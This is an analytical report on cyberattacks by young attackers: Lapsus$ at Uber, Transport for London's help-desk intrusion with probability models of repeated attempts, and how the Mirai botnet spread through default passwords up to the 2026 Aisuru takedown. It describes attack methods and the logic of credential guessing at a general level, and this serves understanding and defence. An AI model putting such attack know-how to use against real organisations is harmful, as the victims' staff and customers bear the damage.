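According to Uber, the intruder next got into several other employees' accounts, which gave him greater permissions in several tools, including Slack and the company's Google email and documents. He then announced himself to the whole company on Slack and changed a network setting so that some internal websites showed employees a graphic image.

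CyberArk reconstructed the missing steps from press reports and its own specialists' analysis. The contractor's account had no special rights, but it could open a shared folder that too many people had access to. A script in the folder contained an administrator's login to Uber's password vault, which stores the company's most powerful credentials. The intruder could use that login to retrieve the other credentials. He reportedly reached the single sign-on system and the controls of Uber's cloud storage.

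Companies buy password vaults to get administrators' passwords out of spreadsheets and scripts. If this account is right, someone had left the credentials for Uber's vault in a script.

Uber's statement doesn't mention the script or the vault. Tenable, another security company, noted that the story comes from the attackers and declined to assume it was true. CyberArk also had a commercial interest in telling it, since it sells vaults and the one at Uber came from another supplier. The story is plausible and fits Uber's outline. The Board later listed a script in a shared folder among its examples, but it cited CyberArk, so its mention isn't independent confirmation.

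The intruder took less than we might expect given his access. Uber said he downloaded some Slack messages and accessed or downloaded information from an invoice-management tool. He could also see outside researchers' reports of security flaws, though Uber had already fixed the flaws in any reports he could open. The company found no sign that he had reached the systems behind its apps, or its databases of card numbers and trips. Uber wrote this four days after the break-in became public, while it was still investigating. Prosecutors later put the damage at nearly $3 million.

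Uber believed the attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$. In August 2023, a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old member of the group, had carried out the attack. Insurance Journal (2023) described the attack as part of a solo spree he carried out while on police bail. He attacked the finance company Revolut two days before Uber, accessing the details of around 5,000 customers, and later broke into Rockstar Games. Attributing the attack to Lapsus$ may therefore overstate how organized it was. Based on the jury's findings, a teenager acting alone could get from a contractor's password to administrator-level access at a company as large as Uber.

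### Stolen source code and deleted records

The Board collected figures for what Lapsus$ and similar groups took, but it warned that its list mixes press reports, victims' disclosures and the attackers' own claims.

| Victim | Reported theft | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37 GB of source code from over 250 projects | Press report on files that Lapsus$ published; Microsoft confirmed the break-in but not the amount |
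| Samsung | 190 GB of source code | Press report on published files |
| Nvidia | 1 TB, of which about 150 GB came out | The attackers' claim for the total |
| Globant, a software company | 70 GB of source code and project documents, with administrators' passwords | Published files; the company confirmed a breach |
| Vodafone | 200 GB of source code | The attackers' claim |
| Brazil's Ministry of Health | 50 TB, stolen and deleted | A security company's report and press coverage |

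The size of a leak is a poor measure of the harm it does. Microsoft said that a single compromised account had given the intruders limited access, that no customer data was involved, and that its security doesn't depend on keeping its code secret. If so, the leak was embarrassing but not very dangerous. The Nvidia files did more damage outside the company. They included two of the digital certificates Nvidia used to sign its software, which computers use to check that a program comes from Nvidia. Criminals later used them to sign malicious programs.

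The Brazilian case is more serious and less certain. The attackers disabled systems that the ministry needed to run its vaccination programme and issue digital vaccination certificates. The security company DarkOwl claims that they also deleted the national vaccination database. Deleting a live database doesn't destroy its backups, so the claim doesn't establish how much data Brazil lost permanently. The Board also did not establish that Lapsus$ carried out the attack.

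Microsoft reported that Lapsus$ often deleted a company's systems after copying the data, which set off the company's emergency response. The intruders then joined the crisis calls, where they could learn how much the company knew and make their demands. The Board reported that the intruders once took over a shared screen and deleted systems while the company watched.

Some attackers also published the private details of security specialists who were trying to stop them, and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the specialists' homes.

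### What Marks & Spencer and the Co-op lost

Two British retailers attacked in April 2025 reported losses far larger than the damage at Uber. Marks & Spencer had to stop taking online clothing orders for seven weeks. Sharecast News' *M&S profits slump 25% after cyber attack hits sales* (2026) gives an estimate of £300 million in lost operating profit, and the company received £100 million from its insurers. The attackers also took customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and order histories, but no financial details.

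Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack hits full-year results* (2026) reports a different figure, £131.3 million, for costs linked to the incident, which the company lists separately from its adjusted profit. Adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million in the year to March 2026. The drop of about £210 million is close to what remains of the £300 million after the insurance payment, although other factors also affect a year's profit.

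The Co-op (2026) estimated that the attack reduced its revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million, though neither figure was audited. The lost profit consisted of £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. The attackers stole the data of all 6.5 million Co-op members, according to City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026).

The Co-op attributed the financial damage to its own response, because it had restricted its systems to contain the attack. That restriction may well have been right, since the alternative could have cost more. But it means an intruder can cause losses on this scale without shutting a company down, just by getting far enough in that the company can't trust its own systems. Uber took internal tools offline for the same reason, but its apps kept running and its losses stayed small.

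These losses are much better documented than the attackers' link to Scattered Spider, which remains unproven.

### Whether anyone paid Lapsus$

Lapsus$ stole a lot of data but was bad at making money from it. According to the Board, its demands were often badly coordinated. One company received several, with different amounts and deadlines, while the attackers were already offering its source code at auction. Executives at another company ignored the emailed demands, and nothing further happened. The attackers defaced a media company's website with a ransom note but did not name a sum.

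Some of the demands weren't for money. The group threatened to publish Nvidia's files unless the company removed a limit that made its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. When Nvidia refused, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The Board couldn't establish whether anyone bought it.

The FBI had found no evidence of ransom payments to Lapsus$ and didn't know of the group selling any stolen data. But a security company told the Board it had seen the group extort organizations and some of them pay. Other people the Board interviewed disagreed about how much money had been paid, if any.

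Both accounts may be accurate. The FBI mostly learns about ransoms from victims who report them, and it acknowledged that some might have paid without telling the police. A company that pays to keep a theft quiet has a reason not to report it. A security firm that helps victims may see payments that the FBI doesn't. But the claim about payments comes from a single firm that the Board didn't name, and it included no amounts or victims that anyone could check.

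The group's only large demand with a known outcome brought in nothing. In August 2021, it demanded $4 million from the British phone companies BT and EE, and Information Age reports that nobody paid. The teenagers involved did make some money in that period by stealing from individuals. SC Media reports that they used stolen SIM data to take cryptocurrency worth nearly 100,000, but doesn't specify the currency of that figure.

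A few victims may therefore have paid Lapsus$ quietly, but there is no good evidence that ransoms gave the group a steady income. US prosecutors allege $115 million in ransoms in the Scattered Spider case, which suggests that the same kind of access could be worth far more to people who followed up their demands.

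## Persistence: the Transport for London intrusion and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

All of these methods can fail. Help desk workers may refuse to reset passwords, employees may reject login requests, and stolen passwords may be out of date. An attacker who fails can try again, as two teenagers did when they attacked Transport for London (TfL) in 2024.

The case is unusually well documented because one of the intruders recorded it. Much of the detail before the court came from videos on Owen Flowers's computer, according to the sentencing remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. But Flowers and Thalha Jubair pleaded guilty on the day their trial was due to start, so no jury tested the prosecution's account. The judge also left most of the technical detail out of the remarks, and it is public mainly through press reports of what prosecutors and investigators said.

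### Four days inside Transport for London

The attack began at 5 p.m. on Saturday, August 31. According to Graphic Online's *Teen hackers who live streamed cyber-attack on TfL jailed*, the pair chose a Saturday night because staff were less likely to notice them. Jubair worked from his parents' flat in east London and Flowers from his grandmother's home. The judge said they acted with "others unknown".

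They started with partial login details for TfL employees. A senior National Crime Agency officer, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), said these came from "well-known online criminal marketplaces and forums". The pair then had to get TfL to reset an employee's second proof of identity. The officer said this took "multiple attempts" and called the two men persistent.

Reports from the court differ slightly on this point. LBC and Graphic Online both say that the pair tricked the help desk into resetting a password. Both versions could be true, since an impostor with only part of an employee's login might need both a new password and a new second proof of identity. None of these reports gives the number of attempts, which matters because succeeding on the third call would be very different from succeeding on the thirtieth.

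Once inside, the intruders logged in to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and worked their way up to the highest administrator rights. The prosecutor described this as "using TfL's own systems to hack itself". They connected through remote servers to hide their location, and they set up virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) inside TfL's systems to destroy evidence. They also created several back doors, or hidden ways to return. They searched for London celebrities in the database of people with Oyster cards, which passengers use to pay fares, and then tried to get at banking details.

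Geo News reports that the hackers worked up to 16 hours a day, while LBC and Graphic Online describe a single 16-hour session, which would have run from Saturday afternoon until 9 a.m. on Sunday.

TfL noticed the intruders fairly quickly. TfL's *Matters Arising and Actions List* (2024), a committee paper, records that TfL identified suspicious activity on Sunday, September 1, with support from the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security. Graphic Online, however, reports that the National Crime Agency raised the alarm. The intruders kept their access until Tuesday, September 3.

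To get the hackers out, TfL logged out all its staff, cut off all remote access and finally disconnected its systems from the internet. The judge called these measures "extreme and desperate". The prosecutor said the attack ended "because TfL threw them out rather than they chose to stop".

Transport for London (TfL) had to shut down its own systems to remove two teenagers, because closing one stolen account does little good if the intruders have administrator rights and several back doors. Shashi Verma, TfL's chief technology officer, told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the city's mayor, that even on the tenth day "you do not know whether the incident is over or not" (London Assembly, *Cyber security at the GLA*, 2026).

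Verma also said that an exercise with TfL's executives in June 2023 had been very useful because they had already practised who would make which decisions. TfL has an interest in praising its own preparations, but the National Crime Agency also thought the exercises and quick response had probably limited the damage, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*.

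### What the attack cost

The trains and buses kept running, but 148 systems stopped working, and staff had to replace some critical ones with slow manual procedures. According to the National Crime Agency, all 27,000 employees had to go to a TfL office to have their passwords reset.

The attack disrupted bookings for Dial-a-Ride, a transport service for disabled people, and took live train times offline. TfL also stopped accepting applications for the photocards that give children, students and others cheaper travel. Some had to pay full fares and wait for refunds, which the London Assembly said caused hardship. By March 2025, TfL had cleared the backlog and processed more than 350,000 cards.

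The data theft was larger than it first appeared. In November 2024, TfL said that the intruders had accessed "some limited customer data" and that it had contacted around 5,000 customers as a precaution. Graphic Online reports that the stolen database contains details of as many as 10 million customers and that criminal groups still share it.

The National Crime Agency puts TfL's losses and recovery costs at £29 million. The judge used about £25 million for repairs, excluding protection against future attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TfL also claims £10 million in lost income, which probably explains why Computer Weekly gives a total of almost £40 million.

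As at the Co-op, much of the disruption came from the victim's own defensive measures. TfL told its committee that its steps to protect its systems had affected some customers. The National Crime Agency's announcement doesn't distinguish the systems the intruders damaged from those TfL switched off. The harm from those measures still counts as part of the attack's damage, since TfL would have had no reason to take them otherwise.

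### The hypothetical £56 billion

The National Crime Agency also said the attack could have cost the UK economy up to £56 billion if it had shut down the transport network. That is about 1,900 times what TfL lost, and the estimate depends on several things that didn't happen.

The intruders would have had to decide to destroy the systems. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) pointed to chats suggesting they would "nuke access". But the CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* acknowledges that only the two of them knew their ultimate aim. Prosecutors accepted guilty pleas on the basis that the pair had been reckless. The judge called the £56 billion figure "highly speculative" and said the consequences behind it "neither occurred nor were intended".

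They would also have needed enough access to stop the trains. The prosecutor told the court that they could have "shut down TfL completely". TfL was more cautious in its statement to the court, saying it was "possible" that they could have caused catastrophic damage to many technology systems, leading to serious and lengthy disruption to transport. The trains ran while 148 systems were down, so they can't depend on all of TfL's computers. But someone trying to wipe systems might have hit others that the trains do need.

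Finally, the closure would have had to last a long time, though the National Crime Agency didn't say how long in its announcement. The CPS says that TfL oversees an average of 9 million journeys a day. If each lost journey cost the economy £50, which is only an illustrative figure, a complete closure would cost £450 million a day, or £56 billion after about four months. In that time, many passengers would start working from home or find other ways to travel.

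Geo News reports that the actual damage took six months to fix, so a long outage is possible. But repairing office and payment systems for six months is very different from having no trains or buses for four months. The intruders probably could have done much more than £29 million of damage, though the £56 billion figure is poor evidence of how much more.

### How repeated attempts add up

The pair called the help desk repeatedly, and simple probability helps show how much an attacker gains by trying again. The percentages here are illustrative, since the court record gives no success rate for such calls.

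Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of getting in within 10 attempts, about 64 percent within 50, and 87 percent within 100. On these assumptions, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly get in eventually, even if the help desk refuses nearly every caller.

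This calculation leaves out the risk that a failed attempt will end the attack. A help desk worker may find a call suspicious and report it, and the company may then lock the account and block further requests. Let q be the probability that an attempt ends the attack in this way. Each attempt now has three possible results: the attacker gets in, the company stops the attack, or the call fails and the attacker can try again.

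An attacker with unlimited time keeps going until he gets in or the company stops him. He may get in on his first attempt, with probability p. He may also have one harmless failure and then get in, with probability (1 − p − q) × p, or two harmless failures and then get in, and so on. Adding up all these possibilities gives:

p / (p + q)

If p is 2 percent and q is 5 percent, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 2/7, or about 29 percent. Without detection, it would approach 100 percent as he kept trying. With detection, extra attempts soon add little. His chance has already reached 28 percent after 50 attempts, because by then the attack has almost certainly ended in success or detection. The average attack lasts only about 14 attempts.

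The result depends only on the ratio of p to q, so working faster or longer can't push an attacker's chances past this limit. To do that, he has to become more convincing or harder to notice. Starting on a Saturday night was an attempt at the latter. If such timing cut q from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of success would rise from 29 percent to 67 percent.

Likewise, a help desk that gets no better at spotting impostors can still protect the company by reporting odd calls more often. If q rises to 20 percent while p stays at 2 percent, the attacker's chance of success falls to 9 percent. A machine has an obvious advantage over a teenager in stamina, but stamina alone therefore helps little against a single organization that watches for failed attempts.

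### Attacking many organizations

An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can also move on to another when one stops him. Suppose he attacks ten companies, with an independent 2 in 7 (about 29 percent) chance of getting into each. His chance of getting into at least one is 1 − (5/7)^10, or about 97 percent. On average, he gets into about three.

| Attack (illustrative figures) | Chance of at least one success |
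|---|---|
| One attempt at one organization, p = 2% | 2% |
| 50 attempts at one organization, no detection | 64% |
| Unlimited attempts at one organization, q = 5% | 29% |
| Unlimited attempts at each of ten organizations, q = 5% | 97% |

Persistence against one target is therefore a different advantage from breadth across many. Detection limits what an attacker can achieve through persistence, but the attacker can get around that limit by attacking more organizations. This helps a great deal if any large company will do, but not if the attacker wants one particular company's secrets, because that company's risk is still 29 percent.

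Better detection still makes the attacker's job harder. If all ten organizations raised q to 20 percent, his chance of getting into at least one would fall from 97 percent to about 61 percent. He would need to attack about 35 organizations to get back to a 97 percent chance. Each of those attacks needs its own research, stolen logins and calls, so the extra work could deter a small group, though it wouldn't make the attack impossible.

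Verma made a similar point when he rejected the suggestion that TfL had been especially vulnerable. He told the London Assembly that every organization is vulnerable and "it is just a question of who gets on the radar". He was defending his own department, but if attackers choose their targets loosely, a victim may have been no weaker than organizations they didn't attack.

Flowers did move on quickly. Three days after TfL removed the pair from its network, police arrested him at home while he was attacking two American health systems, SSM Health and Sutter Health. The judge said he had not got nearly as far into their networks as into TfL's.

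The US case against Jubair suggests a wider range of targets. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the roughly 120 alleged intrusions had at least 47 victims in the United States, including a critical infrastructure company and the US Courts. These untested claims cover break-ins but not failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from them, because a group that got into 120 networks might have tried 150 or 1,500.

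### When the attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, which is often untrue. After a suspicious call, a help desk may warn its staff to expect more. That lowers p and raises q, so later attempts are worth less than the formulas suggest. But the attacker may also learn from the failed call, such as which security questions the help desk asks, and that raises p.

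Repetition also can't overcome a rule the attacker can't get around. Suppose that half of all companies reset passwords only in person, so phone calls never work there, while at the other half each call works 4 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, but 50 calls to a company picked at random succeed about 43 percent of the time instead of 64 percent, even if nobody detects the caller. No number of calls can raise that above 50 percent. After the attack, TfL reset passwords in person, which had the same advantage over telephone resets but took a lot of staff time.

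An attack can continue after the defender detects it. TfL spotted its intruders on Sunday and didn't get them out until Tuesday. Detection is much more valuable during the help desk calls, when the company can stop the attack by refusing a reset, than after the intruders have administrator rights.

Organizations may not be independent of each other either. If all ten companies in the example use the same outside help desk, and an attacker who fools it gets into all of them, he has only one target. His chance of getting into at least one company then falls from 97 percent to 29 percent. The average number of break-ins is still about three, but a break-in at all ten companies is far more likely.

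The Greater London Authority, the city government run by the mayor, had a milder version of this problem. It shares some of TfL's computer systems, so an attack on one could affect the other.

Many companies also share a weakness even though they have no staff or systems in common. The Hacker News cites Google's security guidance that companies should verify a caller's identity before they reset a password, register a new device or change a second proof of identity. Attackers who learn to talk their way through these procedures at one company can use the same skill at the next. This raises p at all of the companies while leaving them separate targets, so trying many of them becomes more effective.

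If one victim quickly tells other companies how the callers behaved, their help desks can prepare. Verma said that TfL belongs to several groups that exchange such information. But Jules Gascoigne, who gave evidence at the same hearing, said that organizations still hold back because they don't want to put themselves or their customers at risk. As long as they do, a caller caught by one help desk can try another whose staff haven't been warned.

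An attacker's attempts on different targets are also linked by his risk of arrest. A company that catches him may call the police, and an arrest ends all his attacks at once. The ten-company example leaves this out by assuming that being caught by one company doesn't affect his attempts on the other nine. The National Crime Agency said that its convictions would probably have been impossible if TfL hadn't involved the police early. The arrest over TfL also stopped Flowers's attacks on the two American health systems.

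## Automation: how Mirai turned a short list of default passwords into a botnet

A person phoning help desks can make only one call at a time. Mirai tried default passwords automatically, and every device it took over began trying them on other devices. The botnet therefore searched faster as it grew, without extra work from its operators.

### How Mirai spread

Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's published source code to work out how it spread. An infected device picked internet addresses at random, skipping a fixed list that included those of the US Department of Defense, and checked whether a machine at each address accepted remote logins. If one answered, Mirai tried 10 pairs of usernames and passwords, drawn at random from a list of 62. Many pairs on the list were the factory settings of particular cameras, video recorders and routers. Others used words that any manufacturer might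 choose, such as "guest".

When a username and password worked, the infected device sent them and the new device's address to a server the operators controlled. A separate program then logged in to the new device, identified its system type, and installed the matching version of Mirai. The software disguised itself, shut down rival malware, and closed the remote-login service so nobody else could get in the same way. The new device then looked for more victims while waiting for an order to attack.

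An earlier program called BASHLITE had already guessed factory logins, using six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's list included nearly all of those and added many more, and its search was faster because it didn't wait for one address to answer before trying the next.

Mirai also disappeared when a device restarted. An owner could remove it by briefly unplugging an infected camera, but the camera would still have its factory password when it came back on.

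### Why ten guesses were enough

Suppose that a device's login is on the list and that Mirai is equally likely to pick any of the 62 pairs. The ten guesses in one visit then include the right pair with probability 10/62, or about 16 percent. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 visits succeeds is:

1 − (52/62)^20 ≈ 97 percent

On average, a device on the open internet would have received 20 visits from Mirai in a little over four hours. The estimate comes from a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where researchers recorded all incoming traffic. From August 2016 to February 2017, the telescope recorded 116.2 billion Mirai probes, or about 24,700 per address, which is 117 a day. Mirai chose its targets at random, so other addresses got roughly as many.

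This is only a rough average, and it includes months in which many people were running their own copies of Mirai, some of which targeted other weaknesses. But it shows why restarting a camera did little good. Another infected device could find it again the same day.

The help desks in the earlier examples could limit an attacker's chances by reporting odd calls and locking accounts, but nobody was watching the cameras' logins. Bursztein recommended in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that manufacturers limit the rate of login attempts, which would have given the devices a similar, simple defence. Without that limit, failed guesses barely slowed Mirai.

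The original program could not break into a device whose owner had changed the password to something unusual, no matter how many times it tried.

### How large the botnet grew

Bursztein and the other researchers could recognize Mirai's probes by a number in each message that opens an internet connection. This number is normally random, but as a shortcut, Mirai set it to the address it was contacting. The researchers would have expected about 86 such matches by chance in all their data.

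The probes came from 55.4 million different addresses, but this greatly overstates the number of infected devices because internet providers often give a customer's equipment a new address. The researchers instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

By that measure, Mirai began on August 1, 2016, when a single machine at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. The botnet appeared 40 minutes after the scan stopped. In its first minute, 834 devices were searching for others, and within ten minutes it had infected 11,000. Early on, it doubled in size about every 75 minutes.

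Mirai's growth then slowed. Had it kept doubling every 75 minutes, the 834 infected devices would have become more than 54 million after 20 hours. The actual number was about 64,500. Mirai also spread more slowly than some older self-spreading programs. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, had doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster every 9 minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that the devices' weak hardware, the small number of passwords, or a bottleneck in the program that installed Mirai may have slowed it.

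In September 2016, the botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. More than 40 percent of them were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. The number briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, then fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

The peak came after a new version of Mirai appeared on November 26, so factory passwords alone don't explain it. This version, written after the code became public, also exploited a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers. A blog post that the researchers cite had described the flaw almost three weeks earlier. Bursztein later credited the default logins with all 600,000 infections, but the study he co-wrote doesn't support that. The best figure for infections through default passwords is the 200,000 to 300,000 devices infected in September. Mirai's creators gave a similar figure of more than 300,000 in their plea documents,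 according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

### A protection business for game servers

Mirai came out of a dispute over video games. Minecraft is a building game that people often play together on privately run servers, and in the mid-2010s the most popular servers earned a lot of money. Players leave a server that responds slowly, so a server's operator could profit by flooding a competitor with traffic.

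Jha and White ran a company called ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against such floods. According to KrebsOnSecurity, they attacked organizations and then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them protection. They later brought in Norman to help build and run the botnet. PBS reports a slightly different motive, that they wanted to bring down rival Minecraft servers so players would come to their own. They could have had both motives.

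The protection business may also help explain Jha's attacks on Rutgers University. The attacker taunted the university online and urged it to spend money on protection against floods. But KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report that ProTraf ever offered to sell Rutgers that protection, so this is only a possible motive.

### The attacks on OVH and Brian Krebs

In September 2016, the botnet attacked OVH, a large French hosting company, and Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity. CyberTalk's (2017) summary of the court papers lists both among the men's targets. The researchers also traced the attack on Krebs's site to the servers that controlled the original botnet.

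The OVH attack began on September 18 and came in bursts over about a week. It targeted a Minecraft server run by an OVH customer. OVH said 145,000 devices had taken part and the traffic exceeded one terabit (a trillion bits) per second. Bursztein found the device count believable but noted that the traffic volume was much higher than the researchers saw in other Mirai attacks. OVH didn't take part in their study, so they couldn't check that figure.

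The attack on Krebs's site, which began on September 20, was measured better. It peaked at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. More than 175,000 devices took part. If they all sent the same amount, each sent only about 3.5 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

Those defences were among the best available. Akamai, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, was protecting the site free of charge. The attack was nearly twice as large as any Akamai had seen before, and after several days it began to cause problems for the company's paying customers. Akamai then dropped the site because protecting it for free had become too expensive. The attackers had forced the site offline without breaking into anything, and it stayed offline until Google took over its protection.

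An attack this large can also overload the networks that carry its traffic to the target. Elliot Peterson, an FBI agent quoted by PBS, said that floods at a certain scale pose "an existential threat to the internet" and that Mirai was the first botnet he had seen reach that level.

It is less clear who ordered each attack. The three men also rented out the botnet, so their customers may have ordered some of the attacks.

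### What others did with the code

On September 30, about ten days after the attack on Krebs's site began, Jha published Mirai's source code and announced that he was retiring. According to the Open University, many people believe he did this to distract the police. Once many people had the code, finding it on someone's computer would no longer show that that person had written it.

Within days, several new botnets were competing for the same devices. The researchers found 33 sets of control servers that had nothing in common, though some operators probably ran more than one. They also set up a computer that posed as an infected device. Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, it received orders for 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims.

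Many of the targets were game servers. Others had no obvious connection to each other, which suggests that some operators were selling attacks to anyone who would pay. One botnet attacked a Russian cooking blog 157 times. Operators also attacked each other, and nearly a tenth of the control servers were targets.

The most famous attack came from one of these new botnets. On October 21, 2016, it flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn ran part of the system that turns a site's name into the numerical address a computer needs to reach it, and its customers included Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and PayPal. Their sites were still working, but for several hours many people's computers couldn't find them.

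The attackers were probably targeting Sony's PlayStation Network rather than any of those companies. All the Dyn addresses they attacked were linked to it, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day. According to court documents summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the attackers wanted to take the network offline for a sustained period. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

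Only one person is known to have pleaded guilty to the Dyn attack, and that person was not one of Mirai's three authors. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the plea in 2020 but withheld the person's name because the defendant was a juvenile at the time of the attack. The announcement also doesn't identify the others who took part. The attackers may have used machines outside the Mirai botnet as well, since only 71 percent of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched devices that the researchers had seen running Mirai's scans, compared with 96 percent for the attack on Krebs's site.

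A British man, Daniel Kaye, used a different version of Mirai. He admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors, including the phone company Lonestar Cell. He was also responsible for the version that exploited the router flaw, which accidentally knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline in Germany. Kaye said he had only wanted to add the routers to his botnet, but his faulty software crashed them. He was 29, older than the other people in these cases, and had worked as a hacker for hire before Mirai existed. A German court gave him a suspended sentence.

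| Target | Start of attack (2016) | Who ran the botnet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVH | September 18 | Mirai's authors | Bursts of traffic for about a week, aimed at a Minecraft server |
| Krebs's website | September 20 | Mirai's authors | Offline for several days |
| Dyn | October 21 | An unnamed juvenile and others | Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for hours |
| Lonestar Cell | October 31 | Kaye, for a competitor | 616 attacks by February 2017; effect on Liberia's internet disputed |
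| Deutsche Telekom | November 26 | Kaye | About 900,000 customers offline by accident |

### Probation for the authors

After giving up Mirai, Jha and Norman used a botnet for advertising fraud, with the hijacked devices imitating people clicking on advertisements. The fraud brought in about 200 bitcoin, worth over $180,000 in January 2017, and attracted far less attention than the floods.

The three men faced up to five years in prison on each charge. In September 2018, a federal judge in Alaska instead gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, which is more than a year of full-time work. He also ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution, and they gave up a significant amount of cryptocurrency.

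They avoided prison because they had helped the FBI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*, their work had contributed substantially to other investigations, and their sentences required them to continue it. The sentences covered Mirai and the advertising fraud. Prosecutors in New Jersey handled the Rutgers attacks separately.

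### Writing the program and running it

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques can threaten well-defended targets, which is hard to dispute as a description of how Mirai got into the devices. Guessing a factory password takes no skill. However much a company spends on its own security, it can still be attacked with equipment that belongs to strangers, and neither Akamai nor Dyn could do anything about the passwords on cameras in Colombia.

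Mirai used a novice technique, but the three men who wrote it had to be competent programmers who understood how floods work, though they didn't need rare talent. The program had to run on many different kinds of hardware, search the internet efficiently from machines with very little computing power, and control hundreds of thousands of them. It could launch ten kinds of flood. The men also kept improving it. Between August 7 and the end of September 2016, 24 different versions turned up in a public malware database, as the program gained more passwords and got better at hiding.

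People without those skills could use the finished program. The best evidence is the botnet that attacked Dyn. Its operators never noticeably changed the program, but by one measure it became the largest Mirai botnet, slightly ahead of the original. Another operator kept adding new passwords, and that botnet ranked 19th out of 33. The ranking is rough because it estimates size from how often devices at one American internet provider looked up each botnet's control servers. Still, it suggests that operators could succeed without improving Mirai, and that improving it didn't guarantee success.

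Some operators don't seem to have understood what they were running. One ordered an attack on every address on the internet at once, possibly as a test. This would have spread the traffic so thinly that it probably did little harm anywhere.

Running Mirai well took some skill, though much less than writing it. An operator needed servers, domain names for the infected devices to contact, and a way to keep rivals from taking over the devices. Bursztein noted that very few of the copies grew large enough to take down a major website. The person who pleaded guilty over the Dyn attack was young but had helped to run botnets since about 2015.

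The gap still matters a great deal, because somebody only had to write the program once. After Jha published it, people who couldn't build a botnet from scratch could still launch a very large attack. Lapsus$ benefited in the same way from free tools for copying passwords and mapping networks.

A copied program also has its authors' limits. When a device rejected all 62 logins, Mirai had no other way in, though a person or perhaps an AI agent might have thought of one. Mirai could get into such devices only after someone like Kaye added a new method, and Kaye made a mistake that ruined his own attack.

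### Aisuru and the takedown of March 2026

People are still building on Mirai almost ten years later. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, published by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, describes dozens of variants run by unrelated groups. It cites a ranking by Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic, that put Mirai third among the most common types of network-level attack in early 2025.

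Mirai's most powerful recent descendant is Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025, its operators or their associates used it to start a variant called Kimwolf. Home routers normally shield the devices behind them from the rest of the internet, and the original Mirai could reach only exposed devices. Kimwolf could reach devices behind the router, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the weakness that made this possible. That slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets soon copied the method.

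On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted to disrupt the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Together, they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the peak of the attack that took Krebs's site offline. Court documents allege that Aisuru alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands. The operators also sold other criminals access to the infected devices, so their customers didn't need to know how to build or run a botnet.

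The Kimwolf suspects may be as young as Mirai's creators were. KrebsOnSecurity named a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator and reported, from unnamed sources, that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. In May 2026, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man charged with running Kimwolf. No court had tested these accusations at the time of those reports.

Police and companies took over or shut down much of the equipment that controlled the botnets, but this didn't repair the infected devices or fix the weaknesses that had let the attackers in. Censys found that only 9 percent of Aisuru's known control servers were still active after the takedown. Within four months, however, the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the takedown. Volunteers submit these reports to a public database, so the increase could partly reflect more people looking for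 Aisuru.

Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Nokia, which took part in the operation. Its record-breaking attacks became less frequent, but the number of devices available for floods each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Similarly, in October 2016, the original Mirai botnet gave way to many others competing for the same equipment.

Many of Mirai's descendants still guess factory passwords, which fits Censys's argument that they have more devices to attack but no better methods. The argument doesn't fit the largest ones, since Censys also reports that Aisuru's operators keep finding and exploiting new flaws in devices' built-in software. Guessing passwords is still easy, but operators who want the biggest botnets now seem to need other methods too.

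The supply of weak devices has hardly shrunk. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a small web server whose development ended in 2005. Chip makers often include Boa in the software they supply to device manufacturers, some of whom may not know it is there. Owners usually can't replace it themselves, because only the manufacturer can issue an update, and many older products will never get one.

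## What stopped the groups

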